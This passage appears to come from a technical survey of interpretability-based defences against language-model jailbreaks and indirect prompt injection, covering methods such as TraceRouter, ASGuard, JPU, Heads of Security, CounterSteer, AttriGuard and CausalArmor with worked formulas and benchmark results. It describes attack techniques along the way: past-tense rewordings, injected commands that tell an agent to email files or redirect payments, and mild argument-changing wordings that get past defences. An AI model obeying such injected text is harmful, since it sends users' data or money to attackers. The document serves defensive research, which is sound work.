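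Attention doesn't account for all of the effect either. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) tested a defence that skips the layers most susceptible to a jailbreak. When the defence skipped only the attention in those layers, 39% of jailbreaks still succeeded, compared with 22% when it skipped the layers' whole output. The study suggests that attacks that spread their influence over many layers can evade the defence, because no single layer stands out enough to be skipped.

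### How TraceRouter finds a pathway

Shi and colleagues presented TraceRouter at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). They based it on the view that harmful content travels along a route through the model. Their lay summary compares the method to cutting the dangerous wires in a machine instead of switching off a large part of it.

The method first looks for the onset layer, where the harmful content begins to stand out. It uses pairs of prompts, one sensitive and one not, and gives each layer a score:

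SS = the average over all pairs of (SA − CD)

SA is the attention between the words that make the prompt sensitive and the nouns they describe, averaged over all heads. CD measures how much the attention at the remaining words differs between the two prompts. Subtracting CD from SA lowers the score of layers where any change of wording would shift the attention. The onset layer is the first local peak in this score. If the scores for five layers are 0.05, 0.12, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.31, the onset layer is the third, even though the fifth scores higher.

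In a test on an image model, choosing the layer at the first peak gave a defence success rate of 99.2%, while choosing the layer at the highest peak gave only 63.7%. The undefended model's rate was 82.2% on what appears to be the same test, so a badly chosen layer can be worse than no defence. The score is also better suited to short image descriptions, where an adjective makes a noun sensitive, than to long jailbreaks, which may contain no such pair of words.

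At the onset layer, a sparse autoencoder represents the activations with a small number of active features. For each feature, Shi and colleagues multiply how often it is active by its average strength, and subtract the result for non-sensitive prompts from the result for sensitive ones. A feature that is active on 60% of sensitive prompts with strength 5, and on 10% of non-sensitive prompts with strength 2, scores 3.0 − 0.2 = 2.8. A feature that responds equally to both kinds scores zero. The autoencoder's decoder translates the top features back into the model's units, and the units with the largest values, positive or negative, become the sources.

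The next step tests what depends on these sources. The researchers set them to zero, run the model again and record how much each unit in the later layers changes. They combine the result with two facts about the unit's normal behaviour to get its feature influence score:

FIS = f × μ × Δ

Here f is how often the unit's activation is above zero, μ is its mean activation when it is, and Δ is the average size of the change after the sources go to zero. Four invented units show how the score works:

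| Unit | f | μ | Δ | FIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 2 | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| B | 1.0 | 5 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.1 | 3 | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| D, always negative | 0 | – | 2.0 | 0 |

Unit A joins the pathway. B is the strongest but barely depends on the sources, and C depends on them but is rarely active. D changes as much as C, but the score excludes it because its activation never rises above zero. Excluding such units is a weakness wherever negative activations carry information, as they can in the residual stream.

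Another limitation is that the score measures how much the sources affect a unit but not how much the unit affects the model's answer, so a unit can score highly and contribute little to the harmful output.

### What the suppression does to an activation

In each later layer, a mask marks the units with high scores. The mask splits the layer's activation Z into a part on the pathway, Z_P, and the rest, Z_notP. TraceRouter then scales only the first part:

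Z′ = (1 − λ)Z_P + Z_notP

Suppose Z = (4, 1, −2, 3) and the mask marks the first and third units. Then Z_P = (4, 0, −2, 0) and Z_notP = (0, 1, 0, 3).

| λ | Scaled pathway part | Resulting activation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (4, 0, −2, 0) | (4, 1, −2, 3) |
| 1 | (0, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0, 3) |
| 2 | (−4, 0, 2, 0) | (−4, 1, 2, 3) |

At λ = 1 the selected part is removed, which matches the description of cutting a wire. At λ = 2 it keeps its full strength but its sign is reversed. Shi and colleagues found that λ = 2 worked best when they tuned the method on the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.4. On prompts that tend to produce nudity, the defence success rate was 82.2% without the defence, 92.8% at λ = 1 and 99.2% at λ = 2. At λ = 3 it rose only to 99.7%, and the images matched their prompts clearly less well.

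On that model, removing the signal accounted for about three fifths of the improvement, and reversing it accounted for the rest. At λ = 2, later layers receive the opposite of the harmful signal, so the method resembles steering more than removal.

In practice, each path in TraceRouter is a mask over units in several layers. The mask scales a unit's whole activation, so every later component that reads the unit gets the changed value, including components that were using it for something harmless. This is less selective than cutting a true path, which would stop one unit from influencing a particular later unit while leaving its other connections alone.

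In *Circuit Discovery Helps Detect LLM Jailbreaking* (2026), researchers identify the connections involved in a jailbreak, about 5% of the model's total, and set them to zero. The altered model writes only the first token of the reply, and the original model writes the rest. The researchers use the result to help detect jailbreaks.

Shi and colleagues support their formula with a first-order approximation. If L is a loss that is high when the model tends to produce harmful content, then

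L(Z′) ≈ L(Z) − λ(∇L · Z_P)

The harmful tendency falls if the gradient ∇L and the selected part Z_P point in broadly the same direction. Shi and colleagues argue that the influence score ensures this, but the score doesn't use the gradient of L. They make a similar argument for ordinary abilities, which should survive if the gradient for useful tasks is nearly perpendicular to Z_P. The two parts of the activation are perpendicular because no unit belongs to both, but a harmless task can still need some of the masked units. The measurements are therefore better evidence than the derivation.

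### TraceRouter's results on language models

The next table gives the percentage of attacks stopped. Template attacks put the harmful request inside a fixed piece of text.

| Attack | Llama-3-8B | With TraceRouter | Mistral-7B | With TraceRouter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 88 | 99 | 4 | 98 |
| AutoDAN, another automatic attack | 87 | 100 | 22 | 99 |
| Template | 98 | 100 | 2 | 100 |
| Attacker supplies the opening words | 41 | 100 | 1 | 99 |
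| Template and opening words | 2 | 99 | 4 | 98 |
| Average | 63.2 | 99.6 | 6.6 | 98.8 |

The gains over the undefended models were very large, but strong alternatives scored nearly as high. Circuit breakers averaged 97.4% on Llama and 90.6% on Mistral. HumorReject, which trains a model to answer harmful requests with a joke, reached 98.8% and 96.6%.

Scores on a multilingual version of MMLU fell from 71.3% to 70.5% on Llama and from 63.0% to 62.5% on Mistral. Shi and colleagues also say the method avoids over-refusal, but they support this with sample conversations and give no over-refusal rate for either model.

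Most of the experiments that test the explanation used only image models. In one, the researchers amplified the pathway instead of suppressing it, and Stable Diffusion's success rate fell from 82.2% to 72.2%. In another, they suppressed random units with similarly strong activations, and the rate fell to 68.7%. Both results suggest that the tracing found units that matter for nudity in images. The tests of λ, the onset layer and the autoencoder's size also used image models. The paper describes an autoencoder with 3,072 features, four times the width of the activations, which implies activations of 768 numbers, whereas Llama-3-8B uses 4,096. The paper doesn't state which λ or onset layer the researchers used for the language models.

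In one comparison, suppressing the whole pathway worked better than suppressing only the source units, in both language models and image models. Shi and colleagues take this as proof that harmful content depends on routes through several layers. But suppressing the pathway also changes more units, which might help regardless of where those units are. Suppressing an equal number of randomly chosen units in the later layers of a language model would distinguish between the two explanations.

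Developers need to train an autoencoder and repeat the tracing for each new architecture. After that, the defence adds little running time. Shi and colleagues say on the conference page that the results need broader replication.

### Finding the heads that a jailbreak uses

Before suppressing particular heads, a defender has to find them. Activation patching could do this, but it takes a separate run for every connection, and a language model has a vast number of connections between heads, MLPs, input and output. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) introduced edge attribution patching (EAP), which uses gradients to estimate the effects of patching all the connections. According to *Beyond Patching* (2026), EAP needs only a small, constant number of forward and backward passes.

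For a connection from component u to component v, the estimate is

score = (z′ − z) · ∇L

Here z is u's activation in one run, z′ is its activation in a contrasting run, and ∇L is the gradient of the chosen measure with respect to v's input. If u's activation changes from 1 to 3 and the gradient is 0.5, the score is 2 × 0.5 = 1. The method scores every connection and keeps those with the largest scores as a circuit, the part of the network that seems to produce the behaviour.

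*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) explains that the estimate fails where the gradient is close to zero, because the score is then small even if the activation matters a lot. Suppose a unit outputs zero for negative inputs and passes positive ones through unchanged. If its input goes from −1 in the first run to 3 in the second, its output rises from 0 to 3. But the gradient at −1 is zero, so the estimated effect is 4 × 0 = 0.

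*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) fixes this by averaging the gradient along a straight line between the two inputs, a variant called EAP-IG (for "integrated gradients"). In the example, the gradient is 0 for the first quarter of the line and 1 for the rest, so the average is 0.75 and the estimate becomes 4 × 0.75 = 3, which is correct. The method requires one gradient calculation for each step along the line.

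### ASGuard

In *ASGUARD*, Park, Park and Kang (2025) used EAP-IG to repair a narrow weakness. Many models that refuse a harmful request will answer it when the user rewords it in the past tense, perhaps because it then looks like a question about history. The researchers took 100 harmful requests, produced 20 rewordings of each, and had GPT-4.1 judge the answers.

They then built circuits for cases where the model refused the present-tense request but answered the past-tense one, and for cases where it refused both. They classed heads that appeared only in the circuits of successful jailbreaks as vulnerable, and found 11 in Llama-3.1-8B, 7 in Qwen2.5-7B, 9 in Gemma-2-9B and 10 in OLMo-2-7B. The MLPs appeared in both kinds of circuit, so they did not help distinguish the cases.

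ASGuard gives each vulnerable head a scaling vector s, with one factor for each of the numbers, or channels, in the head's output H:

H′ = H ⊙ s

Scaling the output H = (2, −1, 4) by the factors s = (0.5, 1, 0) gives (1, −1, 0), whereas ablation would give (0, 0, 0). Training sets the factors so that the model gives a fixed refusal to harmful requests phrased in the past tense, while the original weights stay frozen. Developers can then merge the factors into the weights, so scaling adds no computation at run time.

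The last stage, which Park and colleagues call preventative fine-tuning, keeps the scaling vectors attached but frozen and trains the model's own weights to refuse:

L = −log P(refusal | request; θ, s)

Training changes only the weights θ. Because the vulnerable heads are weakened during training, the model has to learn to refuse without relying on their normal behaviour. The researchers use stronger scaling here than when they test scaling alone, and remove it at the end, so the finished model contains only the new weights. ReFAT similarly trains a model to refuse while part of its internal state is impaired.

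The next table gives the success rate of past-tense attacks as a percentage.

| Model | Undefended | Heads ablated | Scaling only | ASGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42 | 29 | 13 | 8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51 | 41 | 37 | 8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 38 | 34 | 26 | 19 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 28 | 22 | 17 | 9 |

The final stage also repaired damage from the scaling. On Gemma, scaling alone cut the MMLU score from 72.2% to 50.3%, and the full method brought it back to 72.2%.

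These rates may overstate ASGuard's effectiveness, because the training and test requests both come from JailbreakBench's 100 harmful behaviours. The test therefore mostly measures whether the model refuses new wordings of requests it has already learned to refuse. Stronger evidence is that the Llama model trained only on past-tense attacks also became more resistant to two other attacks. GCG's success rate fell from 15% to 1%, and that of LogiBreak, which restates requests as logical formulas, fell from 30% to 15%. Training ASGuard specifically for those attacks gave almost the same results, 1% and 13%.

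### Why ablation did less than scaling

Park and colleagues attribute the weak effect of ablation to what the heads do. A simple classifier could distinguish past from present tense with up to 77% accuracy using the activations of some of Llama's vulnerable heads. The researchers think such heads signal that a request is historical, and that this signal prevents the usual refusal. Zeroing the heads also disrupts later refusal mechanisms and does not correct the earlier assessment that misled the model. Scaling can weaken some of a head's channels while keeping or strengthening others.

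Scaling also differs from ablation in that it involves training, which can help even when applied to the wrong heads. When the researchers ablated random heads, the success rate fell by only 1 or 2 percentage points. But when they trained scaling vectors for ten random heads in Llama, it fell from 42% to 25%. The same training on the vulnerable heads lowered it to 13%, so training random heads achieved more than half of that improvement. After the final fine-tuning stage, the success rate was slightly lower with random heads than with vulnerable ones (5% against 8%), although the model with random heads refused many more harmless requests.

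After applying ASGuard, Park and colleagues rebuilt the Llama circuits and found that ten of the eleven original heads were no longer on the list of vulnerable heads. Two heads that had appeared in the circuits of both successful and failed attacks were now on it. Fine-tuning had therefore changed which heads the remaining successful attacks relied on, so a developer repeating the method would have to search for vulnerable heads again. The researchers also warn that some small models are too sensitive for this kind of intervention.

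### Adjusting heads according to the prompt

ASGuard's factors are the same for every prompt. Obidov, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *AttentionSwitch*, let the factor vary. Their method multiplies the whole output of a head by one positive number, α, which it computes afresh at each token of the prompt:

α = exp[λ g(q · w / √d + b)]

The vector q is the head's query, rescaled to a standard size, and d is its length. The query determines what the head attends to at that token. Training sets w and b, the function g is nonlinear, and λ controls how far α can move from 1. With α = 0.5, the output (2, −1, 4) becomes (1, −0.5, 2). Because α is always positive, it can weaken or strengthen a head's output but cannot reverse it, whereas TraceRouter reverses the output at λ = 2.

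The method also chooses the heads and their scaling factors together. During training, it repeatedly tests sets of 20% of the heads and adjusts both the selection and the factors to make refusals more likely on harmful prompts and normal answers more likely on harmless ones. Obidov and colleagues argue that the best place to intervene depends on what the intervention does.

Their experiments compare the two ideas. With only 30 training examples, the full method rejected an average of 96.6% of harmful prompts across five models and nine kinds of attack, counting plain harmful requests as one kind. Choosing the heads first and training the scaling afterwards gave 92.7%, while keeping the joint choice but using fixed factors gave 82.9%. Adapting the factor to the prompt therefore mattered more than how the method chose the heads. In another test, scaling every head gave 92.3% and using ASGuard's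 selection procedure gave 94.7%, so careful selection helps, but the method still works fairly well without it.

ASGuard did poorly in these tests. With the same 30 examples, it raised the average rejection rate from 71.2% to 79.5%, and on DeepSeek-7B it made almost no difference (61.7% to 62.1%). With 120 examples, the average reached 85.6%. These results come from a paper on a competing method, and Park and colleagues designed ASGuard to fix a weakness to one known attack, using far more examples of that attack. Still, the results suggest that ASGuard is less useful as a general defence than its results against past-tense attacks imply.

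Arai, Shibahara and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreak Defense in LLM via Attention Head Analysis and Selective Intervention*, change heads without any additional training. They compare a harmful prompt that the model refuses with an adversarial version that gets a harmful answer, and look for the heads that influence which answer the model gives. They then interpolate between the two sets of activations. In the simplest form this is

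h′ = (1 − t)h_attack + t h_refused

If a head's activation is (1, 4) under the attack and (3, 0) for the refused prompt, t = 0.5 gives (2, 2). Setting t = 1 would be ordinary activation patching, used for defence instead of diagnosis. On Llama-2-7B-chat, the average success rate of attacks including GCG and AutoDAN fell from 39.3% to 1.1%.

Moving a head towards its state during a refusal makes sense if an attack works by disrupting heads that normally support refusal. Yin, Han and Li (2026), in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, found such heads in two Llama models. Successful attacks suppressed a small group of them, mostly in early layers, while other heads in the middle layers still registered that the request was harmful. Disrupting a few of the suppressed heads made the models comply with most harmful requests, but disrupting random heads rarely did.

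A defence that picks heads or units by how strongly they respond to harmful prompts may suppress both those that help write the harmful answer and those that help the model recognise the request as harmful. Suppressing the second kind makes the model worse at detecting harmful requests. ASGuard partly avoids this problem by comparing jailbreaks that succeed with jailbreaks that fail. TraceRouter compares sensitive prompts with non-sensitive ones, so its mask could include both kinds of unit.

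### Retraining the pathway

JPU (Jailbreak Path Unlearning) also traces paths through the model, but retrains the weights along them instead of scaling activations at run time. Wang and colleagues argue that simply pruning a path suppresses activations without teaching the model what to do instead, and risks damaging its abilities.

The training repeats three steps. First, the system tries some known jailbreak prompts on the current model, keeps those that the model is unlikely to refuse, and creates variations of them. The model changes as it trains, so the attacks must change too. In a comparison on Llama-2, training on a fixed collection of attacks gave consistently weaker protection, even when the collection was diverse.

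Next, the system looks for the neurons that carry these attacks towards a compliant answer. It works backwards from the score for the word "Sure", a common opening for such answers, and calculates a flow for each neuron in the MLPs:

Flow = |W| × |A × ∇A|

Here W is the weight, A is the activation, and ∇A is the gradient of the score for "Sure" with respect to that activation. With a weight of 0.5, an activation of 2 and a gradient of 3, the flow is 0.5 × 2 × 3 = 3. The system subtracts the flow on ordinary prompts from the flow on jailbreaks, so a neuron with flows of 1 on ordinary prompts and 3 on jailbreaks scores 2, while one with flows of 3.8 and 4 scores only 0.2. The neurons with the highest scores form the mask. Unlike TraceRouter's influence score, this score accounts for the effect on the output. But it assumes that harmful answers begin with an agreeable word, and an attack that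 leads to a different opening might use another route.

In the last step, JPU updates the weights with the loss

L = L_refuse + βL_safe + λL_useful

The first term makes refusals more likely. The second pulls the model's internal representation of the attack towards the average representation of a set of safe examples. The third preserves performance on ordinary text. The first two terms update only the connections in the mask, while the third updates the whole model. The experiments set β to 4 and λ to 1, which puts a lot of weight on the second term.

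The main test combined about 70,000 jailbreak prompts from six methods. On Llama-2-7B-chat, the attack success rate fell from 21.2% to 4.4%, compared with 8.2% for the next-best defence and 11.2% for circuit breakers. On Llama-3-8B, it fell only from 16.4% to 12.2%, compared with 14.1% for the next-best defence. Conversation scores dropped slightly, from 6.31 to 6.24 on Llama-2 and from 8.10 to 7.98 on Llama-3. Refusals of harmless XSTest prompts also fell, from 28.8% to 22.4% on Llama-2 and from 3.2% to 1.6% on Llama-3.

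Wang and colleagues ran the random control that TraceRouter lacks for language models. When they replaced the traced mask with a random one of the same size, Llama-2's attack success rate rose almost to that of the undefended model. The success rate also depended on which layers JPU acted on. On a subset of the attacks, it was 23.1% with only the first eleven layers, 13.1% with the next ten, 10.8% with the last four, and 6.5% with all the layers from the middle to the end. This supports the case for acting along a route, although the full version again covers more of the model than the last-four-layer version.

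Five of the six attack methods in the combined test also supplied training prompts, though with different templates, and the training and test prompts drew their harmful requests from the same collection of 50. The results are therefore better evidence of how the defence handles new variations of known attacks than of how it handles unfamiliar ones.

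## Limiting what untrusted text can influence

The defences described so far look for harmful content, but an indirect prompt injection may not contain any. "Forward the latest invoice to this address" is an ordinary request when the user types it, but an attack when it comes from a web page the user only wanted summarised. The request contains little that would trigger a refusal direction or a circuit breaker, because the only problem is its source. Another group of defences therefore treats prompt injection as an information-flow fault, in which text supplied as data gains the influence of an instruction. These defences try to remove that influence while letting the model read the text.

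### How a model confuses data with instructions

An agent, meaning a model that can call software tools, receives the developer's instructions, the user's request, its own earlier reasoning and the results of its tools as one sequence of tokens. Tags mark the role of each part. Developers train the model to obey text with a user tag and to treat text with a tool tag as information only. The architecture does not enforce this distinction, since the same attention heads process every part.

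Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, argue that models infer a text's role mostly from how it sounds. To measure this, they wrapped identical passages of neutral web text in five different role tags and trained a linear probe to identify the tag from the model's activations. Since the passages were the same, the probe could learn only the effect of the tags. For each token, the probe gives a probability, which they call Userness, that the model represents the token as user text.

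Real users' messages were then put inside tool tags. In four models, Userness stayed between 76% and 88%, and the probability of the tool role never exceeded 20%. If the tags determined the role, Userness should have dropped to about zero.

A probe can detect something that the model doesn't use, so Ye and colleagues also tested behaviour. In 1,000 trials, an agent had to summarise a web page containing a command to send a secret file to a stranger. The command stayed the same while the text around it varied. The agent obeyed in 2% of the trials where the command had the lowest Userness and in 70% of those where it had the highest. In another experiment, text that imitated a model's own reasoning got it to comply with 61% of harmful requests, and rewriting the same argument in a different style reduced this to 10%.

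If this account is right, a model that resists injections today may only be recognising familiar attacks, so a new wording can get past it. A model that tracked where text came from would ignore commands in tool results, however they were phrased.

### Noticing an injection and following it

A model can detect an injection and still follow it, or miss it and continue with the user's task. In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (2026) tested which internal signals are associated with each outcome. They ran 2,000 injections on each of two models and separated those the model followed from those it ignored. They used AUROC to measure how well each signal distinguished the injections from 1,000 harmless prompts. AUROC is the chance that a random injection scores higher than a random harmless prompt, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

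| Signal | Qwen3.6-35B: followed | Ignored | Gemma-4-26B: followed | Ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention turning away from the user's task | 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| Role probe | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Probe trained to detect injections | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.98 |

The probe trained to detect injections was best at finding failed injections, while attention was best at finding successful ones. This would make sense if attacks succeed by causing the model to draw its answer from the wrong part of the prompt. Gupta and Tembey adapted each method to a common prompt format with a clearly marked boundary between task and data, so the original versions might rank differently.

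Qin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *BASIS*, turn this distinction into a defence. For each head, they measure how the last token of the prompt divides its attention between the developer's instructions and the data:

ρ = S_ins / (S_ins + S_data)

Here S_ins and S_data are the total attention weights on the instructions and the data. The full formula adds a tiny constant to avoid division by zero. If 0.6 of a head's attention goes to the instructions, 0.2 to the data and 0.2 to formatting tokens, ρ is 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75. If an injection swaps the instruction and data shares, ρ falls to 0.25.

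One probe uses these ratios to estimate whether an injection is present, and another uses them to estimate whether the model will follow it. BASIS rejects the input only if both are positive. Across six models, this kept detection nearly perfect while rejecting far fewer inputs that the model would have handled safely. But rejecting an input leaves the user's task undone, so anyone who can plant an effective injection in a document can stop the agent from working on that document.

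### Gates on attention heads

*Heads of Security* (HoS), published in October 2026, changes the model's attention. It labels every token as trusted, untrusted or template. The system prompt, the user's messages and the model's own output are normally trusted, tool results are untrusted, and formatting tokens are template. Each attention head learns a gate between 0 and 1 for each pair of labels, which controls how strongly a token with one label can attend to tokens with the other.

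For a head with query q and keys K, each of length d, the attention weights become

a = softmax(qKᵀ/√d + log σ(g))

The function σ turns the learned number g into a gate between 0 and 1. The softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides the results by their total, so adding log σ(g) to a token's score multiplies its exponential by σ(g) before the division.

Suppose a head is about to divide its attention between a user's request to count the letters in a word, an injected command to send money, and the template tokens:

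| Part of the prompt | Share before | Gate | Product | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's request | 0.40 | 1.0 | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| Injected command | 0.40 | 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Template tokens | 0.20 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.29 |

Dividing each product by their total, 0.62, gives the last column. The head now takes ten times as much from the user's request as from the injected command. Another head, which copies facts from documents, can learn to leave its gate open for untrusted text, so the model can still summarise the page.

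Only the ratios between gates matter, so if every token had the same label, the gates would cancel out and the model would behave exactly as before. Real prompts also contain template tokens, so the model's behaviour can change slightly even when all the content is trusted.

Llama-3.3-70B has 80 layers with 64 heads each and nine label pairs per head, so HoS trains 46,080 numbers and does not change the model's weights. Each training example combines a user's instruction with an injected one, and DPO makes the answer to the user's instruction more likely than the answer to the injection.

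The paper compares HoS with two other ways of separating instructions from data. SecAlign uses the same training data and DPO objective as HoS but trains a low-rank adapter, which has 349 million parameters for the 70-billion-parameter Llama. ASIDE rotates the initial vector of every untrusted token by 90 degrees, so the same word starts with different vectors in data and in instructions. In two dimensions, (3, 1) would become (−1, 3), which has the same length but is perpendicular to the original.

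### How the gates hold up

The main adaptive test used RL-Hammer, which trains a language model by reinforcement learning to write injections that work on a particular target. The researchers trained several attackers and tried each on every version of the model. The table gives the best attacker's success rate as a percentage.

| Model | Undefended | SecAlign | HoS |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 97 | 85 | 10 |
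| Llama-3.3-70B | 99 | 82 | 1 |

This is a large difference between two defences trained on the same data, but the figures for HoS may slightly overstate its robustness. The attacker trained against the gated GPT-OSS-20B succeeded so rarely during training (3.2% of the time) that it had little to learn from, and the 10% figure came from an attacker trained against SecAlign. An attacker trained with partial credit for near misses might succeed more often.

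An attack with full access to the weights did better. The researchers had another AI model refine it over 50 rounds specifically against HoS, then ran it on GPT-OSS-20B. It eventually succeeded on half of the test cases with every version of the model, but HoS roughly tripled the computing needed to reach that rate.

HoS also did less damage to ordinary performance. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, with five worked examples in the prompt, GPT-OSS-20B scored 68.3% undefended, 67.2% with HoS, 59.4% with SecAlign and 52.1% with ASIDE. Llama scored 56.3% undefended, 54.8% with HoS and 16.1% with SecAlign. The SecAlign version of Llama often answered one of the worked examples instead of the final question. It seems to have learned this shortcut because the training data contained only single-turn tasks, and more varied data might fix it. ASIDE's main problem was that it left GPT-OSS-20B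 barely able to call tools. The model completed 10% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a standard test of agents under injection, and almost none in three other benchmarks.

HoS and SecAlign performed similarly against fixed attacks on AgentDojo. On Llama, the attack success rate fell from 23.1% to 0.9% with HoS and 2.1% with SecAlign. But on AgentDyn, whose tasks are more open-ended, HoS reduced the share of tasks Llama completed when there was no attack from 33.7% to 18.3%, while SecAlign raised it to 41.7%. HoS may have done badly there because it makes the model ignore instructions in outside content, and AgentDyn includes helpful ones.

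Most heads learned to attend less to untrusted text, but a minority learned to attend to it more. The original GPT-OSS-20B reported 11.0% of the injections in a set of emails. It reported 28.2% with only the gates on that minority active, and 3.1% with all the gates active. The full defence makes the model less likely to obey an injection, but also less likely to warn the user about it. In tests with role probes like those of Ye and colleagues, the gated model recognised tool results as such much more accurately, and injected commands had lower Userness.

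### CounterSteer

A defender can also change the representations of untrusted tokens so that the attention heads that process them receive less instruction-like input. The steering method in *CounterSteer* (Russinovich, 2026) looks for a direction that represents "treat this as an instruction" and subtracts it from every token of every tool result.

The search starts with pairs of episodes that are as similar as possible, except that the model follows the embedded instruction in one and resists it in the other. Russinovich varies the instruction's claimed authority, the requested action, and whether the user has told the model to obey the document. At each layer, the candidate direction is the difference between the mean activations for followed and resisted instructions. A quick screening ranks the candidates by whether separate parts of the data give a similar direction and whether it still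 works on a level of claimed authority left out of the fitting.

The best candidate directions then have to pass a causal check. Subtracting the direction must make the model follow injections less often, and adding it must have the opposite effect. On Llama-3.1-8B, adding it raised the rate from 13.5% to 55.8%. Gemma-4-31B already followed every injection in this test, so only subtraction could be checked. One rejected direction distinguished held-out attacks cleanly, but steering with it left the success rate at about 30%.

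The capability check rules out defences that work by making the model passive. The defended model must not fail to act more often than the undefended one, and the search for the right strength also requires a minimum level of performance on ordinary tasks.

CounterSteer edits the activations of tool-result tokens at a few layers while the model reads the prompt. It subtracts the direction from each activation, then restores the activation's original length. If h = (3, 4) and the subtraction removes (0, 4), the result (3, 0) has length 3 instead of 5, so CounterSteer rescales it to (5, 0). The edit is always on, so there is no detector for an attacker to fool. Prompts without tool results run exactly as before.

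The next table gives the share of AgentDojo attacks that succeeded. The last column gives the number of harmless tasks the model completed with the defence, as a percentage of the number completed without it.

| Model | Undefended | CounterSteer | Harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 47.5 | 7.9 | 94.4 |
| Qwen3-30B | 48.9 | 7.2 | 94.1 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 23.9 | 0.6 | 92.9 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 22.2 | 5.6 | 100 |
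| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.0 | 5.0 | 100 |

The Llama result is weak evidence about usefulness, because that model completed only about a quarter of the tasks to begin with. The 94.4% for gpt-oss-20b ignores unusual spaces and dashes in its output, and drops to 85.2% if they count as errors, as they normally would in the benchmark. Steering also lowers performance more when the model has to reason about the steered text. With test questions placed inside a tool result, gpt-oss-20b solved mathematics problems as well as before, but its multiple-choice score fell by 10.8 points and its score for following formatting instructions by 15.2. Random directions of the same size lowered AgentDojo performance at least as much, so much of the loss seems to come from disturbing the activations at all.

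Russinovich also tested attackers who knew about the defence. An automatic attacker that rewrote its injections six times against the live agent succeeded 17.5% of the time on gpt-oss-20b, down from 67.3%, and 18.8% on Qwen3-30B, down from 73.0%. Strings optimised with full knowledge of the steering vector worked in 2 of 52 cases.

The experiments also show limits to role confusion as a general explanation of why injections succeed. On gpt-oss-20b, successful injections had higher Userness than failed ones, and steering along the axis between user and tool text changed the success rate. On Qwen3-30B, Userness did not predict success and steering along that axis had no effect, although steering along CounterSteer's own direction worked.

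### When the attacker supplies only an argument

CounterSteer is much weaker against injections that change a value the agent passes to a tool than against those that change which tool it calls. For example, if the user wants to pay a bill, the attacker only needs to change the account number. Russinovich searched for wordings that would get past the defence on gpt-oss-20b. Attacks that tried to make the agent call a different tool succeeded on 3 of 18 samples, while attacks that tried to change a value succeeded on 13 of 18. The most effective wordings were mild corrections that claimed no special authority.

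The defence still lowered the success rate of individual attempts from 70.8% to 30.3%. SecAlign did far better in the same search, which broke only 1 of 18 samples, but its training had included similar wordings. SecAlign did poorly against RL-Hammer, which suggests that a stronger attacker could find other wordings that work.

Probe results suggest why steering the tool result isn't enough. Probes on the injected text predicted whether the model would adopt the attacker's value hardly better than chance (AUROC 0.53). Probes at the point where the model wrote the value into the tool call reached between 0.82 and 0.90. In between, the model had typically quoted the injected sentence in its reasoning and then accepted it. By then the information is in the model's own text, which CounterSteer does not edit. Also steering while the model wrote made no clear difference, as 4 of 65 attacks succeeded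 instead of 5.

### Measuring influence from outside

Like other steering methods, HoS and CounterSteer need access to a model's internals. Some guardrails work without that access by changing what the model reads and checking whether its decision changes.

*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) assumes that an injection has to direct the agent's actions, whereas a legitimate tool result provides evidence. When the agent proposes a tool call, another language model rewrites all the tool results so far, turning code-like structures into plain sentences and commands into descriptions. For example, "email the file" becomes "the text asks for the file to be emailed". The agent then chooses its next step again, with the same history of actions but the rewritten results. If it no longer proposes the call, AttriGuard blocks the call. If it proposes the same tool with different arguments, a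 language model judges whether the original call still fits the user's task.

In theory, the quantity of interest is

control effect = log p(call | original results) − log p(call | weakened results)

If weakening the results lowers the probability of a payment from 0.9 to 0.01, the effect is log 90, or about 4.5. If the probability falls only to 0.8, the effect is about 0.12, and the user's request was probably enough to justify the payment. These probabilities are often unavailable for commercial models, so AttriGuard instead checks whether the model still makes the call after the results are weakened.

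AttriGuard stopped every fixed attack on AgentDojo with four models. Attackers who knew the defence and had 200 attempts per case succeeded 6.6% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 9.8% on Llama-3.3-70B, compared with 25% to 82% against the other defences tested. In all the successful cases, the attacker wanted the agent to visit a website, which could pass for a reasonable step in the user's task. Tasks took about three times as long with AttriGuard.

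Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, remove parts of the context instead of rewriting them. They check only privileged actions, such as sending a message or writing a file. For a proposed action Y and a part X of the context C, the influence of X is

Δ_X = log P(Y | C) − log P(Y | C without X)

divided by the number of tokens in Y. Suppose the log-probability of a 10-token payment call is −3 with the full context, −3.5 without the user's request and −9 without a certain email. The influence of the request is then 0.5 / 10 = 0.05, and that of the email is 6 / 10 = 0.6. Since the email has more influence than the user, CausalArmor has a language model clean the email, deletes the agent's reasoning since it read the email, and lets it choose again. A smaller model computes the probabilities, which keeps the check cheap. In the tests by Kim and colleagues, attack success fell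 to nearly zero while speed and usefulness stayed close to those of an undefended agent.

They also derive an upper limit on the chance of a successful attack:

P(attack succeeds) ≤ T × M × e^−(β+γ)

T is the number of steps, M the number of possible malicious actions, β the agent's preference for the right action when it sees no untrusted text, and γ the extra margin after cleaning. With 10 steps, 5 malicious actions and β + γ = 8, the limit is about 1.7%. But the formula assumes that the cleaning works, and an attacker would try to prevent that.

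### Influence is not authority

Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Influence Is Not Authority*, object that tool results are supposed to influence what an agent does. A user who asks an agent to pay Alice may leave it to look up her account number. The payment then depends on the tool result, but the user has authorised it. If an injection changes the recipient to Mallory, the payment also depends on a tool result, but the user never agreed to it.

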